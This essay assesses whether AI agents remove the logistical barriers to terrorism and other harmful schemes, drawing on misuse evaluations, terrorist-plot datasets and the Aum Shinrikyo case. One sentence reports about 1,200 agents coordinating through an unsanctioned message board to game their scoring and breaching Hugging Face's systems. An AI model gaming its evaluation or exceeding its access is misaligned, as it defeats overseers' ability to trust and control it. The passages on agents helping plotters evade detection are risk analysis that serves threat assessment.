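# Do AI agents remove the logistical and project-management barriers to harmful schemes?

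## What besides knowledge stands in the way of a harmful scheme?

A harmful scheme is a multi-step plan to kill or injure people, or to rob, extort or sabotage on a large scale. The main kinds are terrorism, organised crime and large cyberattacks. Researchers call it misuse when someone uses an AI system for such a scheme. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes.

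Most research on misuse has been about whether models teach people dangerous things that they could not easily have learned otherwise. But people who have that knowledge and a sound plan still run short of supplies, miss deadlines, fall out with their partners or give up. AI companies now sell systems that can place orders, send messages and work through long lists of tasks without a person involved at each step, which raises the question of whether these systems can do much of the work of a harmful scheme as well as explain it.

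### Knowing how and getting it done

A harmless example is a resident who wants to hold a one-day music festival in the town park. An afternoon's reading is enough to make a decent list of what a festival needs. The resident then has to get a stage, insurance, toilets and a licence (procurement), and the jobs have to happen in a workable order and by fixed dates (scheduling). Caterers, stewards, musicians and the police each handle part of the plan and need to hear when another part changes (coordination). Somebody also has to keep working on it for five months, including the week when the headline act cancels (sustained work). These four obstacles, which remain even when knowledge isn't missing, are the execution barriers, and any one of them can stop the festival.

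Organisation theorists draw a similar distinction. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the worker must find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people. The paper gives the example of a personnel officer who has to settle some employees' official start dates by a deadline after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, some of whom may contradict each other. The paper adds that headcount is a poor guide to organisational difficulty, because people working independently need little coordination.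 Work is harder to organise when its parts depend more on each other. By that reasoning, a lone attacker with a crude method already faces low execution barriers, so an agent has little to remove.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes would-be attackers by six attributes. Two of these, skill with AI models and prior knowledge of the field, concern what the attackers know. The other four are organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and the time they can give to the effort. The attributes vary independently, so a small extremist cell may have expertise and time but hardly any money or equipment.

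*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how AI and smaller wars might together raise the risk of catastrophe, argues that execution barriers are the main reason that decades of freely circulating bomb-making manuals produced no surge of sophisticated attacks. The argument has some force, but there are other plausible explanations. Very few people want to carry out such attacks, whatever they have read. A manual also cannot answer questions or help when something goes wrong, a limitation the study itself stresses when it compares manuals with AI, so the manuals may have had little effect partly because they teach poorly.

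### Tacit knowledge and detection

Two further obstacles are easy to confuse with the execution barriers. One is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice rather than from written instructions. The festival's sound engineer has it, and the resident will not acquire it from a book. Zhang follows the sociologist Harry Collins in distinguishing know-how that people could write down but usually do not, skill that sits in the body, and understanding that belongs to a community of practitioners. A person with ample supplies, willing helpers and a free year may still lack all three. Zhang also cites research that found tacit knowledge to be a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

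AI may be moving this boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, concludes that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Its main example is a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study tested answers to questions, so it is good evidence about know-how that people could write down but much weaker evidence about manual skill.

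The other obstacle is detection. A festival organiser wants publicity and can advertise for volunteers or ring a professional for advice. A plotter has to hide, and each of those steps would create a witness. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that even extensive experimenting exposes a group to surveillance and infiltration. The risk of detection therefore makes every part of carrying out a plot harder than it would be in lawful work of the same size. Software that replaces a human helper removes one possible informant, but it can also leave a record. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, points out that a terrorist's use of AI may give the authorities advance warning or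 evidence.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot is an AI model used only to answer in conversation, so the person carries out every action. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, code or a payment account. The same model can serve as either. Stein (2026) illustrates the difference in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. A plain language model can draft a letter, list products or recommend shares, while an agent can send the letter, search the marketplace and make the trade.

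Tools determine what an agent can do. Stein distinguishes them from two other properties, autonomy and planning. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds before it comes back to a person, and whoever sets up the agent largely decides that. Planning is the ability to break a large goal into steps and change them when circumstances change. It depends on the underlying model and on its memory, which lets it continue work across sessions. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from the Singapore research school RSIS, adds that an agent can divide a job among sub-agents and direct them.

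AI agents' capabilities clearly correspond to the execution barriers. A browser and a payment account can help with procurement, memory and planning with scheduling, and email and sub-agents with coordination. Software also does not get bored during a long project. This match alone does not show that agents remove the barriers, since an agent that can place an order still cannot make a wary seller fill it.

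Agents increasingly take actions as well as look things up. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Stein estimated from downloads that the share of use going to tools that change things rose from 27% to 65%, though downloads do not show whether anyone ran the tool. Software-related tools made up 90% of the downloads, so most of the growth was in acting on code and files.

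Coordinating software agents is a different problem from coordinating people. Barres and colleagues recount an incident of July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves through an unsanctioned message board to game the scoring of their work, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the process. Few human groups could coordinate on that scale, but the agents did not have to get a frightened accomplice, a slow supplier and a suspicious landlord to do their parts on the same day.

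### Why most misuse studies measured knowledge

Knowledge uplift is how much more a person knows or can work out with AI than they would using only other sources. Researchers use "uplift" on its own more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because different research communities use it for different questions.

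Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a wider measure, harmful capability uplift: how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of person with AI) / (performance of person without AI).

A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means performance rose fivefold. If the person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which is treated as a warning that the model has created a new capability. The formula can measure more than knowledge, depending on the task. A quiz measures knowledge uplift, while a project of several months would measure something closer to uplift in execution.

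In practice the tasks have mostly been short. Zhang lists three usual methods. Automated tests give questions or exercises to the model alone. One of the best known, LAB-Bench, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, and another has 322 questions on practical virology. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one such trial, from March 2026, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. That is a large gain in knowledge, but it leaves open how many of those novices could have obtained anything, recruited anyone or kept a project going for months. Vaccaro and colleagues observe a similar gap in red-teaming, which ends once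 harmful content appears and so doesn't test whether a user could have acted on it.

Researchers have good reasons for focusing on what AI models know. Question sets are cheap, and researchers can repeat them on each new model. When the typical product was a chatbot, it could only provide information, so information was the right thing to measure. Realistic trials also carry legal risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who study AI help with weapons development may inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. AI companies' safety policies also encourage the focus on knowledge, since several describe the attacker they worry about mainly by education or skill. Among the twelve such policies Zhang surveyed, one notable exception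 came from the company Magic, which specified an attacker with undergraduate ability, three months and $1 million of computing power.

Tests of ordinary work do not fill the gap either. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that only 118 (23%) were presented as covering any of six organisational features of work, such as scattered information or divided authority. Almost none covered work with colleagues. The typical benchmark gives the agent its objective, the information it needs and permission to act, and keeps its environment fixed.

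Knowledge tests therefore misjudge the danger, though it is unclear in which direction. If a better-informed novice still gets stuck on procurement, the tests overstate the danger, because a scheme that needs every step to succeed gains little from help with a step that wasn't the obstacle. They understate it if an agent can do the buying, scheduling and following up that the tests leave out.

### Three claims about agents

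The strongest claim is that agents remove the execution barriers. Europol, the EU's police agency, came close to it in its threat assessment on organised crime, dated 18 March 2025 (Riehle, 2025, *EU-SOCTA 2025*). According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*, Europol wrote that fully autonomous AI could open the way to "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". Europol was making a forecast about organised crime, much of which has moved online. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes how agents could help terrorists by connecting planning to execution, chaining tasks from end to end and removing the need for specialists at each handover. It rates a higher success rate for attacks as a realistic possibility in the near term and as likely or probable once agents improve. For the claim to hold, agents would have to manage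 all four barriers, in the physical world as well as on a computer, for as long as a scheme takes.

Agents may instead lower the barriers for only some schemes. Cyberattacks are the most likely case, because nearly every step happens on a computer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that advanced agents already substantially lower the barriers to cyberattacks for people with less technical expertise. Physical schemes look different, even in forecasts by people who worry about them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes real-world deployment as the area where agents are least developed, and concludes that they cannot yet get past purchase screening or strong physical security by themselves. A partial effect could still be large. In *Pandemonium Narrative*, a paper on the Islamic State's use of AI, Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make likely scenarios such as operational planning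 only moderately worse, but they warn that small efficiencies can compound.

Sceptics argue that the barriers that matter are lack of nerve, trust and practical skill, and the risk of arrest, rather than logistics. CSIS makes the fullest case, arguing that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or logistical incompetence, and that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". An agent cannot steady a frightened attacker, but a good one might fix logistical incompetence, and CSIS acknowledges that AI lets small groups do things that used to take more people, time and money. How often each of these problems makes plots fail is therefore a better guide to the effect of agents than the list alone.

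The limited record of terrorists using AI agents does not show whether agents would help them. The *CTC Sentinel* article finds that generative AI has so far made terrorists more efficient, but finds little evidence that it has increased their operational capability. However, it mostly reviews chatbot use. On agents, d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Terrorism*, distinguish between using them to generate ideas, to plan attacks and to carry out attacks. They judge that the rate of such use is currently low and expect it to grow. The rate could be low because agents don't help terrorists or because few terrorists have tried them yet.

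## Why do terrorist plots fail?

The best-documented reason terrorist plots fail is that someone discovers them. Researchers who count failed plots attribute some to the nerves and incompetence that CSIS emphasises, but far more to informants, undercover officers and tips from the public. These counts alone cannot settle which causes matter most, because police may stop a plot that would later have collapsed on its own.

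These researchers distinguish foiled plots from failed ones. A foiled plot is one that the authorities or the public stop before the plotters can carry it out. A failed plot goes wrong because of the plotters' errors or faulty equipment.

### Counting unsuccessful plots

Most public databases of terrorism once left out foiled plots. In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Dahl, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried to fill this gap for attacks on Americans. Dahl searched press reports, government statements and court records from 1987 to October 2010 and found 176 unsuccessful plots, 103 of them planned or aimed mainly inside the United States. A plot counted as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if the attack killed none of its intended targets and caused no significant destruction. Dahl excluded plots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and cases where people had supported a terrorist organisation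 but had not helped to plan violence.

Outsiders stopped 128 of the 176 plots, or 73%. Another 15 failed when attempted, and the plotters called off nine. For the remaining 24, the public record was too thin or contradictory to establish a cause.

Dahl then looked more closely at the 89 domestic plots that outsiders had stopped. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of them (74%). Intercepted calls, emails and online activity helped stop 11, and in eight the plotters happened to run into an alert officer. These categories overlap because several sources often contributed to one case. Dahl concluded that ordinary policing and informants prevent more domestic attacks than clever analysis of scattered clues.

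One of Dahl's cases shows how hard it is to attribute a plot's failure to a single cause. Six men planning to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, asked a shop to copy a video of their weapons training. An employee told the police, and the FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. Agents made the arrests when two of the men tried to buy guns at an informant's apartment. Dahl rightly counts this as a success for human intelligence, but the men exposed themselves through carelessness, and their need for weapons gave the FBI an opportunity to arrest them.

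Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a dataset that includes successful attacks too, built for START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017 and can classify a single plot as partly foiled, partly failed and partly successful. Of these plots, 82% were wholly or partly foiled, and only 15 succeeded completely. Surveillance was the main means of stopping 36% of the foiled plots, informants 29% and community tips 14%. The parent project, START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks*, also covered plots in allied countries and found that surveillance was the most common means of disruption there too.

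START's researchers also recorded how early the authorities discovered each plot. Of the 114 plots with enough information, the authorities discovered 61 while the plotters were only communicating their intent. They ended 13 of those at once and another 21 while the plotters were trying to acquire the means. They discovered 30 of the 114 only as the attackers were carrying them out.

*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a more recent START study, covers 1,201 plots across all ideologies against people or property in the United States from 1990 to 2021. About half were foiled and just over 8% failed. In the rest, the attackers at least managed to use a weapon. For foiled plots meant to kill or injure four or more people, the police got their first warning from members of the community in 33% of cases, from informants or undercover agents in 25%, and from surveillance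 in under 2%. The earlier START figure of 36% for surveillance isn't directly comparable, because it counts the plots that surveillance mainly stopped, and surveillance often begins after a tip.

| Study | Plots counted | Foiled | Failed or called off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans, 1987–2010 | 128 (73%) | 24 (14%) |
| START | 121 jihadist plots against the United States, 1993–2017 | 82%, wholly or partly | 16 (13%), more than half of them also foiled |
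| Jensen and colleagues | 1,201 plots of all ideologies in the United States, 1990–2021 | About 50% | Just over 8% |

In all three datasets, foiled plots outnumber those the plotters spoiled themselves by five or six to one. Nobody knows how many of the foiled plots would have gone wrong anyway, so this ratio doesn't show that plotters are usually competent. The plots that nobody interrupted are better evidence. START's figures imply that there were 22 of these. Fifteen succeeded completely, one succeeded in part and six failed, so nearly a third went at least partly wrong.

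Plots meant to cause mass casualties fared worse in the data from Jensen and colleagues. Outsiders foiled 64% of these plots, 8% failed, and in 28% the attackers used a weapon. Only 9% of the plots killed or injured four or more people. Of the 36% that outsiders did not foil, about three in four therefore fell short of their aim. Some of them fell short because of luck or a quick response by police and bystanders, but the pattern suggests that a large attack is hard to carry out even for people who escape notice.

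By contrast, the latest annual count, Zoschak and Keneally's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026), lists more attacks (39) than disrupted plots (35) for 2025. The total of 74 was up from 58 the year before, although Zoschak and Keneally warn that better identification of incidents may explain part of the rise. Attacks outnumber disrupted plots partly because the review covers more kinds of violence than START did. It includes school attacks by young people from online communities that celebrate violence for its own sake, and the researchers could find no clear ideology in nearly half the incidents. The share of plots that the authorities foil therefore depends heavily on which kinds of violence researchers count.

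### Lone attackers and groups

Two thirds of the jihadist plots in START's data involved only one person, but most of those people were not isolated. True lone wolves, who had no outside guidance and never met anyone they thought was a fellow believer, made up 14% of plots. Lone wolves did better than teams. Of the definite and possible lone wolves, 63% had some success, but that percentage is based on only about 20 cases.

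Terrorist plots fail partly because of leakage, which means telling other people about an attack beforehand. Jensen and colleagues found that plotters had expressed or implied a threat in 48% of the events in their data. In their statistical model of 1,532 records of people involved in violent plots, expressing a threat was associated with 79% lower odds of success, and trying to recruit others with 82% lower odds. Lone plotters tried to recruit others in 16% of their incidents, compared with 64% for people with co-conspirators.

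Threats have also become easier to catch. The frequency of threats rose by more than 20 percentage points between the 2000s and the 2010s, which Jensen and colleagues attribute partly to social media. Strangers who read a threat online don't have the personal tie that often makes friends and relatives hesitate to report someone. The growing use of informants also contributed to the rise, because plotters speak freely to them, unaware that their words will end up in a court file.

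The other part of the explanation is that simpler plots succeed more often. In the same model, plots that the researchers classed as difficult had 82% lower odds of success than the rest. *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents* (Klein, Gruenewald and Smith, 2016) likewise found that plots were more likely to succeed when the perpetrators acted alone, used conventional weapons and took fewer preparatory steps. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) compared deadly attacks with unsuccessful plots between 1990 and 2014. Plotters intended to use bombs in 67% of the unsuccessful plots, but only 8% of the deadly attacks involved bombs.

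Working alone may offer little advantage beyond this silence and simplicity. When Jensen and colleagues controlled for threats, recruitment, difficulty and the other features in their model, working alone no longer had a statistically significant effect. Their best estimate was still that it roughly doubled the odds of success, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Gruenewald and colleagues also found no significant difference, with several offenders taking part in about 42% of the deadly attacks and 50% of the unsuccessful plots.

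Other people can help a plot as well as expose it. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each additional tie to other extremists was associated with 26% higher odds of success, which they suggest may come from shared knowledge and tactical expertise. People who had radicalised in a small clique were also 5.5 times as likely to go on to violence as to stop at vague threats. A plotter who stays silent gives up this help and encouragement. Remote planners, who direct an attacker by messages without meeting them, can provide some of both.

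*Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) describes a record of plots that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built over nearly two decades. The foiled plots in it show that networks kept planning big attacks and that the authorities kept stopping them. Counting only completed attacks hides this and suggests a trend towards small attacks by individuals. Ambitious plots are the hardest to carry out, so the people with most to gain from better logistics are also the people the police already catch most often.

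### Skill that manuals do not teach

Political scientist Michael Kenney's explanation for failure has less to do with the police. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he uses two Greek words to distinguish kinds of knowledge. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that an author can write down in small, explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. Métis is practical cunning, a kind of tacit knowledge that people acquire by doing something repeatedly. It varies from place to place, so street sense learned in London is of little use in an Afghan cave.

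In five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, Kenney interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. Kenney also used news reports and court documents. Kenney mainly found that Islamist militants often lacked métis (practical skill) even when they had plenty of techne (technical knowledge). The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were well educated, but they lacked the practical skill of the petty criminals who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier. Combat experience abroad did not give militants this skill, because guerrilla warfare teaches little about operating secretly in a Western city.

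The attackers who succeeded knew the places they attacked. The London bombers of 2005 had grown up in Britain. Most of the leading figures in the Madrid train bombings of 2004 had lived in Spain for years, and several had worked in the drug trade, which gave them contacts and practice at breaking the law unnoticed.

Kenney gives the example of Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the hijackers in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both were veteran fighters whom al-Qaeda had first chosen as pilots. In southern California they struggled to rent an apartment, learn English and complete pilot training, and they needed help from English speakers who knew the area. Al-Qaeda gave the pilots' jobs to men who had lived in Germany. Only some of the two men's difficulties came from a lack of skill in the usual sense. Learning to fly takes hours of practice, but renting an apartment in a foreign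 language is mostly an errand that software could help with by translating and filling in forms. Métis in Kenney's sense therefore overlaps with the execution barriers.

The case for métis rests on a few famous plots and on interviews, and it is easy to find practical cunning in any plot that worked. Larger datasets give it mixed support. Gruenewald and colleagues found that someone had travelled abroad to train or fight in 38% of deadly attacks and 23% of unsuccessful plots, excluding a sniper spree that would have dominated the figures, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, neither military experience nor training for the plot significantly affected success. Kenney might reply that the theory predicts this, since neither soldiering nor a short course gives people local know-how. None of these researchers measured local know-how itself.

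Skill and detection also affect each other. People can acquire métis, or practical skill, only by practising, and practice gives neighbours and police something to notice. Kenney describes militants who practised less for the sake of security, learned less as a result, and then made mistakes that alert officers could spot. If this is right, some plots counted as foiled were detected because the plotters lacked skill, in some cases because fear of arrest had led them to practise less.

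### Plots missing from the record

Dahl acknowledges that a study of only unsuccessful plots selects its cases by their outcome. Without successful attacks for comparison, it cannot show that informants make the difference, because informants might have been present just as often in plots that succeeded. The later datasets partly address this problem. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, which includes successful attacks, the presence of an informant was associated with 93% lower odds of success, and a bystander's tip with 92% lower odds.

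No dataset reliably captures abandoned plots. Dahl found only nine that the plotters had called off, and describes such cases as rare, or at least rarely known about. One of the nine was Saajid Badat's plan to bomb an airliner, which became public because British police arrested him after he changed his mind. Jensen and colleagues include only people who took at least one concrete step and were then arrested, charged or convicted. Someone who gives up after two months of failing to find a supplier or a partner usually leaves no trace.

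The omission of abandoned plots is the most serious gap in the counts for the question of execution barriers, because these are the plots that the barriers stop most completely. The counts must therefore understate the barriers' effect, though nobody can say by how much. Dahl cites the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins's observation that terrorists talk and fantasise about many more operations than they attempt. Many abandoned plans may never have been serious enough for logistics to matter.

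Sting operations distort the record in the other direction, by adding foiled plots that might never have existed without the police. Gruenewald and colleagues found that informants were involved in over 64% of the unsuccessful jihadist plots they studied, and federal undercover agents in 42%. They doubt that the people caught this way resemble those who carry out attacks, and suggest that many lack the knowledge, skill or resources to do so. In one of their examples, the FBI investigated a 20-year-old college student over a plan to bomb the Los Angeles subway. The student had no established ties to terrorist groups, and one of the online friends urging him on was an FBI informant. Police arrested him in 2014 as he tried to leave the country to join fighters in Syria. He later said he would not have tried to go without the informant's encouragement.

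Stings give a rough idea of what happens when someone else removes the execution barriers. START's data include 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the beginning and let run to the final stage. In most of these, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the plotter to collect them or try to set them off. Evidently, some people who lacked the means to attack were willing to go ahead once a helper provided them. But an undercover officer also provides company and approval, and the FBI chooses whom to approach, so stings cannot show how many people would act with only software to help them.

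Official claims about foiled plots also need checking. Dahl cites a Syracuse University research centre's analysis of cases against people whom the US government had identified as international terrorists in the five years after September 2001. Only about one in five ended in a conviction. *Foiled plots*, an essay on compiling a chronology of European jihadism, recommends "a solid dose of skepticism". The chronology includes a foiled plot only if there is sound evidence of intent, either a specified target or a clear official statement that an attack was in the making, and material steps towards carrying it out.

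Leaving out foiled plots altogether would be worse, because counting only completed attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, according to the Norwegian dataset. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) uses the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail through police action or other causes. It shows that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks, and that adjusting for the strength of a country's security services does not remove the problem.

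### How much failure each cause explains

These researchers directly measured only one of the four possible causes, detection. It ended between half and four fifths of the recorded plots, depending on the dataset. Stings raise that share, as does the fact that a plot can usually be counted only if it reaches a court or a newspaper. Detection would probably remain the leading cause among plots that reached a concrete step, but nobody knows whether it is the leading cause among all the schemes that people seriously consider.

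These data make it almost impossible to tell whether plotters failed because they lacked knowledge or because they lacked practical skill. The datasets count a weapon that did not work as a failure, whether the instructions were wrong or the maker was clumsy. START's category of failure also includes plotters who changed their minds. All these failures together account for between 8% and 14% of recorded plots. The true share of plots in which the plotters lacked the necessary skill must be higher, since outsiders stopped many plots before that skill was tested. Kenney's interviews suggest that practical skill was scarcer than knowledge, at least among militants who had manuals or had been to training camps.

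The evidence on execution barriers is even thinner. Plotters had acquired a weapon in 86% of the records that Jensen and colleagues analysed, and their odds of success were nearly ten times those of plotters without one. These figures are weak evidence that procurement matters enormously or that most plotters manage it. The researchers defined success as using a weapon, so a plotter without one could hardly succeed. Acquiring a weapon is also one of the steps that qualify a plot for the dataset, so many people who never managed it are left out. In some of the stings, the police supplied the weapons.

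None of these counts has a separate category for scheduling and coordination. The closest measure of sustained work is how long plots last. Jensen and colleagues put the average time from choosing a target to an arrest or attack at between one and two years, but in the 2010s nine plots in ten took less than a year and some took only a few weeks. Shorter and simpler plots leave less project management for a person or an AI agent to do.

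Much of the effect of execution barriers probably comes from forcing plotters to deal with other people. The men in the Fort Dix case needed a shop and then a seller, and each contact brought the FBI closer. An AI agent that could buy and schedule without involving anyone else might reduce the risk of detection as well as the work. It would have made less difference to the 61 plots in START's data that were discovered while the plotters were still only communicating their intent, unless those plotters had confided in the agent instead of a person.

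## Do money, staff and good coordination make covert groups succeed?

An AI agent that could make purchases, schedule work and follow up with people would give a small group some of what rich, well-staffed organisations already have, so the history of those organisations is a rough guide to how much agents could add. Money and staff have helped covert groups less than one might expect, at least in ambitious weapons projects. Coordinating people in secret also creates its own risks.

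### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside any government. Bleek describes the programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organisation. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leaders spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

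An organisation like this faced few execution barriers. Its members bought land, equipment and even a surplus military helicopter. They kept returning to the biological programme between 1990 and 1993 despite repeated failures. The police barely interfered. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid, but the police did not know what the land was for. In 1993 officers collected samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

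Detection, the leading cause of failure in the counts of terrorist plots, therefore played little part in Aum's case. Its biological attacks still appear to have harmed nobody. Its chemical programme produced sarin that killed and injured people on several occasions, but this fell far short of the apocalypse that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted.

Researchers agree on this outcome but disagree about how much to blame the difficulty of the task, a lack of practical skill or bad management. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) takes the failure as evidence that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is far harder than many had claimed. Rosenau also thinks cults may be especially unsuited to the work because their paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere makes sound scientific judgement difficult.

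A fuller account from inside the programme came ten years later. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, as part of a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). At the launch, Danzig emphasised tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained people can get further in chemistry by following written instructions. The head of Aum's biological programme had the education but not this hands-on practice. Kenney found much the same gap between militants' technical knowledge and their practical skill.

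Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, gives bungling about as much weight as the difficulty of the task. The cult's leaders had short attention spans. Some members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. Asahara's whims seem to have decided when the biological programme restarted. The cult went ahead with one series of attacks even though its own tests had shown that the product did nothing. But Bleek doubts that better management would have been enough, because even if the cult had got through the earlier stages, several later ones would probably have defeated it. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, find similar management problems in the cult's other programmes and blame them on fantastical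 thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

Bad management cannot be the whole explanation, because the same leaders ran both the chemical programme, which killed people, and the biological one, which didn't. Danzig's point about practical skill explains that difference better. Bad management may still explain why neither programme came close to achieving its aims. A lack of skill is much harder to separate from the difficulty of the task, since a task is often difficult because few people have practised it.

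An AI agent that handled purchasing and scheduling would have added little to Aum, which could already pay people to do both. A good project manager might have checked that one stage worked before starting the next. But the cult's members carried on despite a bad test result, and there is no reason to think that Asahara would have listened to software. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace an order back to it after an attack. Money did not solve that problem, and an agent would not have solved it either, because an order placed by software also leaves a trail.

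Aum is a single, very odd case, and it chose one of the hardest kinds of attack. Bleek warns that a later group might be less inept. The case is good evidence that money, staff and persistence are not enough for a biological weapon, but it provides almost no evidence about simple attacks, which need little of these.

### Why leaders keep records that endanger them

About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out the attacks and killings themselves, and their shared guilt made it hard for any of them to leave. Groups that need more people than that have to supervise them, which leaves traces.

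Leaders of covert groups want to know what their members are doing with the group's money and weapons, and to be able to correct them. To do that they need messages, reports and accounts, all of which can lead the authorities to the group. *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, a book by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, examines how leaders manage this trade-off between control and secrecy, and whether governments can exploit the tools leaders use.

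In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, sent the explosives expert Abu Khabab a letter listing six errors. One was that Abu Khabab had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the difference. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) uses the quarrel to introduce the puzzle of why secret groups often have unreliable members and produce a lot of paperwork, even though they supposedly choose members with great care and have every reason to avoid written records.

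Part of their answer is that luck strongly affects any single operation. A leader who hears that an attack failed cannot tell whether the operative was lazy, frightened or unlucky, and has to judge from a longer track record. Leaders also cannot simply dismiss everyone who disappoints, because recruits are scarce and each new one is a security risk. And leaders themselves are often killed or captured, so a group without records loses track of who did what.

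Shapiro and Siegel set this out in a game-theoretic model. A leader repeatedly chooses which operative to use, and the operative decides how much effort to make, which the leader cannot observe directly. The leader can punish poor work by using someone else next time. But in a small group the leader is always tempted to go back to the most capable person, and an operative who expects this has little to fear. The threat becomes credible only if the leader remembers what each operative did and the operatives can tell when the leader departs from the usual punishment, and records make both possible. The model also helps to explain why groups keep their weaker members. Leaders sometimes do best by giving work to people they know are less capable, because this keeps the best operatives trying hard.

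Shapiro and Siegel examined 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. Fifty-seven described significant trouble with members whose goals differed from their leaders', 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned record-keeping that could have helped the authorities. The count for record-keeping is probably too low, because memoirists have little reason to describe paperwork. The sample is also uneven, with many Irish authors and few Islamists, although captured papers show that al-Qaeda kept plenty of records.

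The Basque separatist group ETA suffered badly because it kept files. In November 1986 French police found a large store of its documents in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of damaging raids. The following year French police captured one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

An AI agent could remove part of this burden. Much of a covert group's paperwork exists because its members have interests of their own, such as a family trip to pay for, which an agent booking tickets would not have. Each human helper an agent replaces is one fewer person for the leader to pay, monitor and discipline. An agent with a good memory could also preserve a group's experience after its leader's death. Broekaert and Clarke argue that members who get their advice from a chatbot send fewer messages for intelligence services to intercept,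 and that members who hand routine chores to a chatbot have more time to plan attacks.

But even if the agent replaces some members, someone still has to carry out the attack, and a distant leader still cannot see how hard that person is trying. The agent can ask for daily progress reports, but a reluctant recruit can lie in them.

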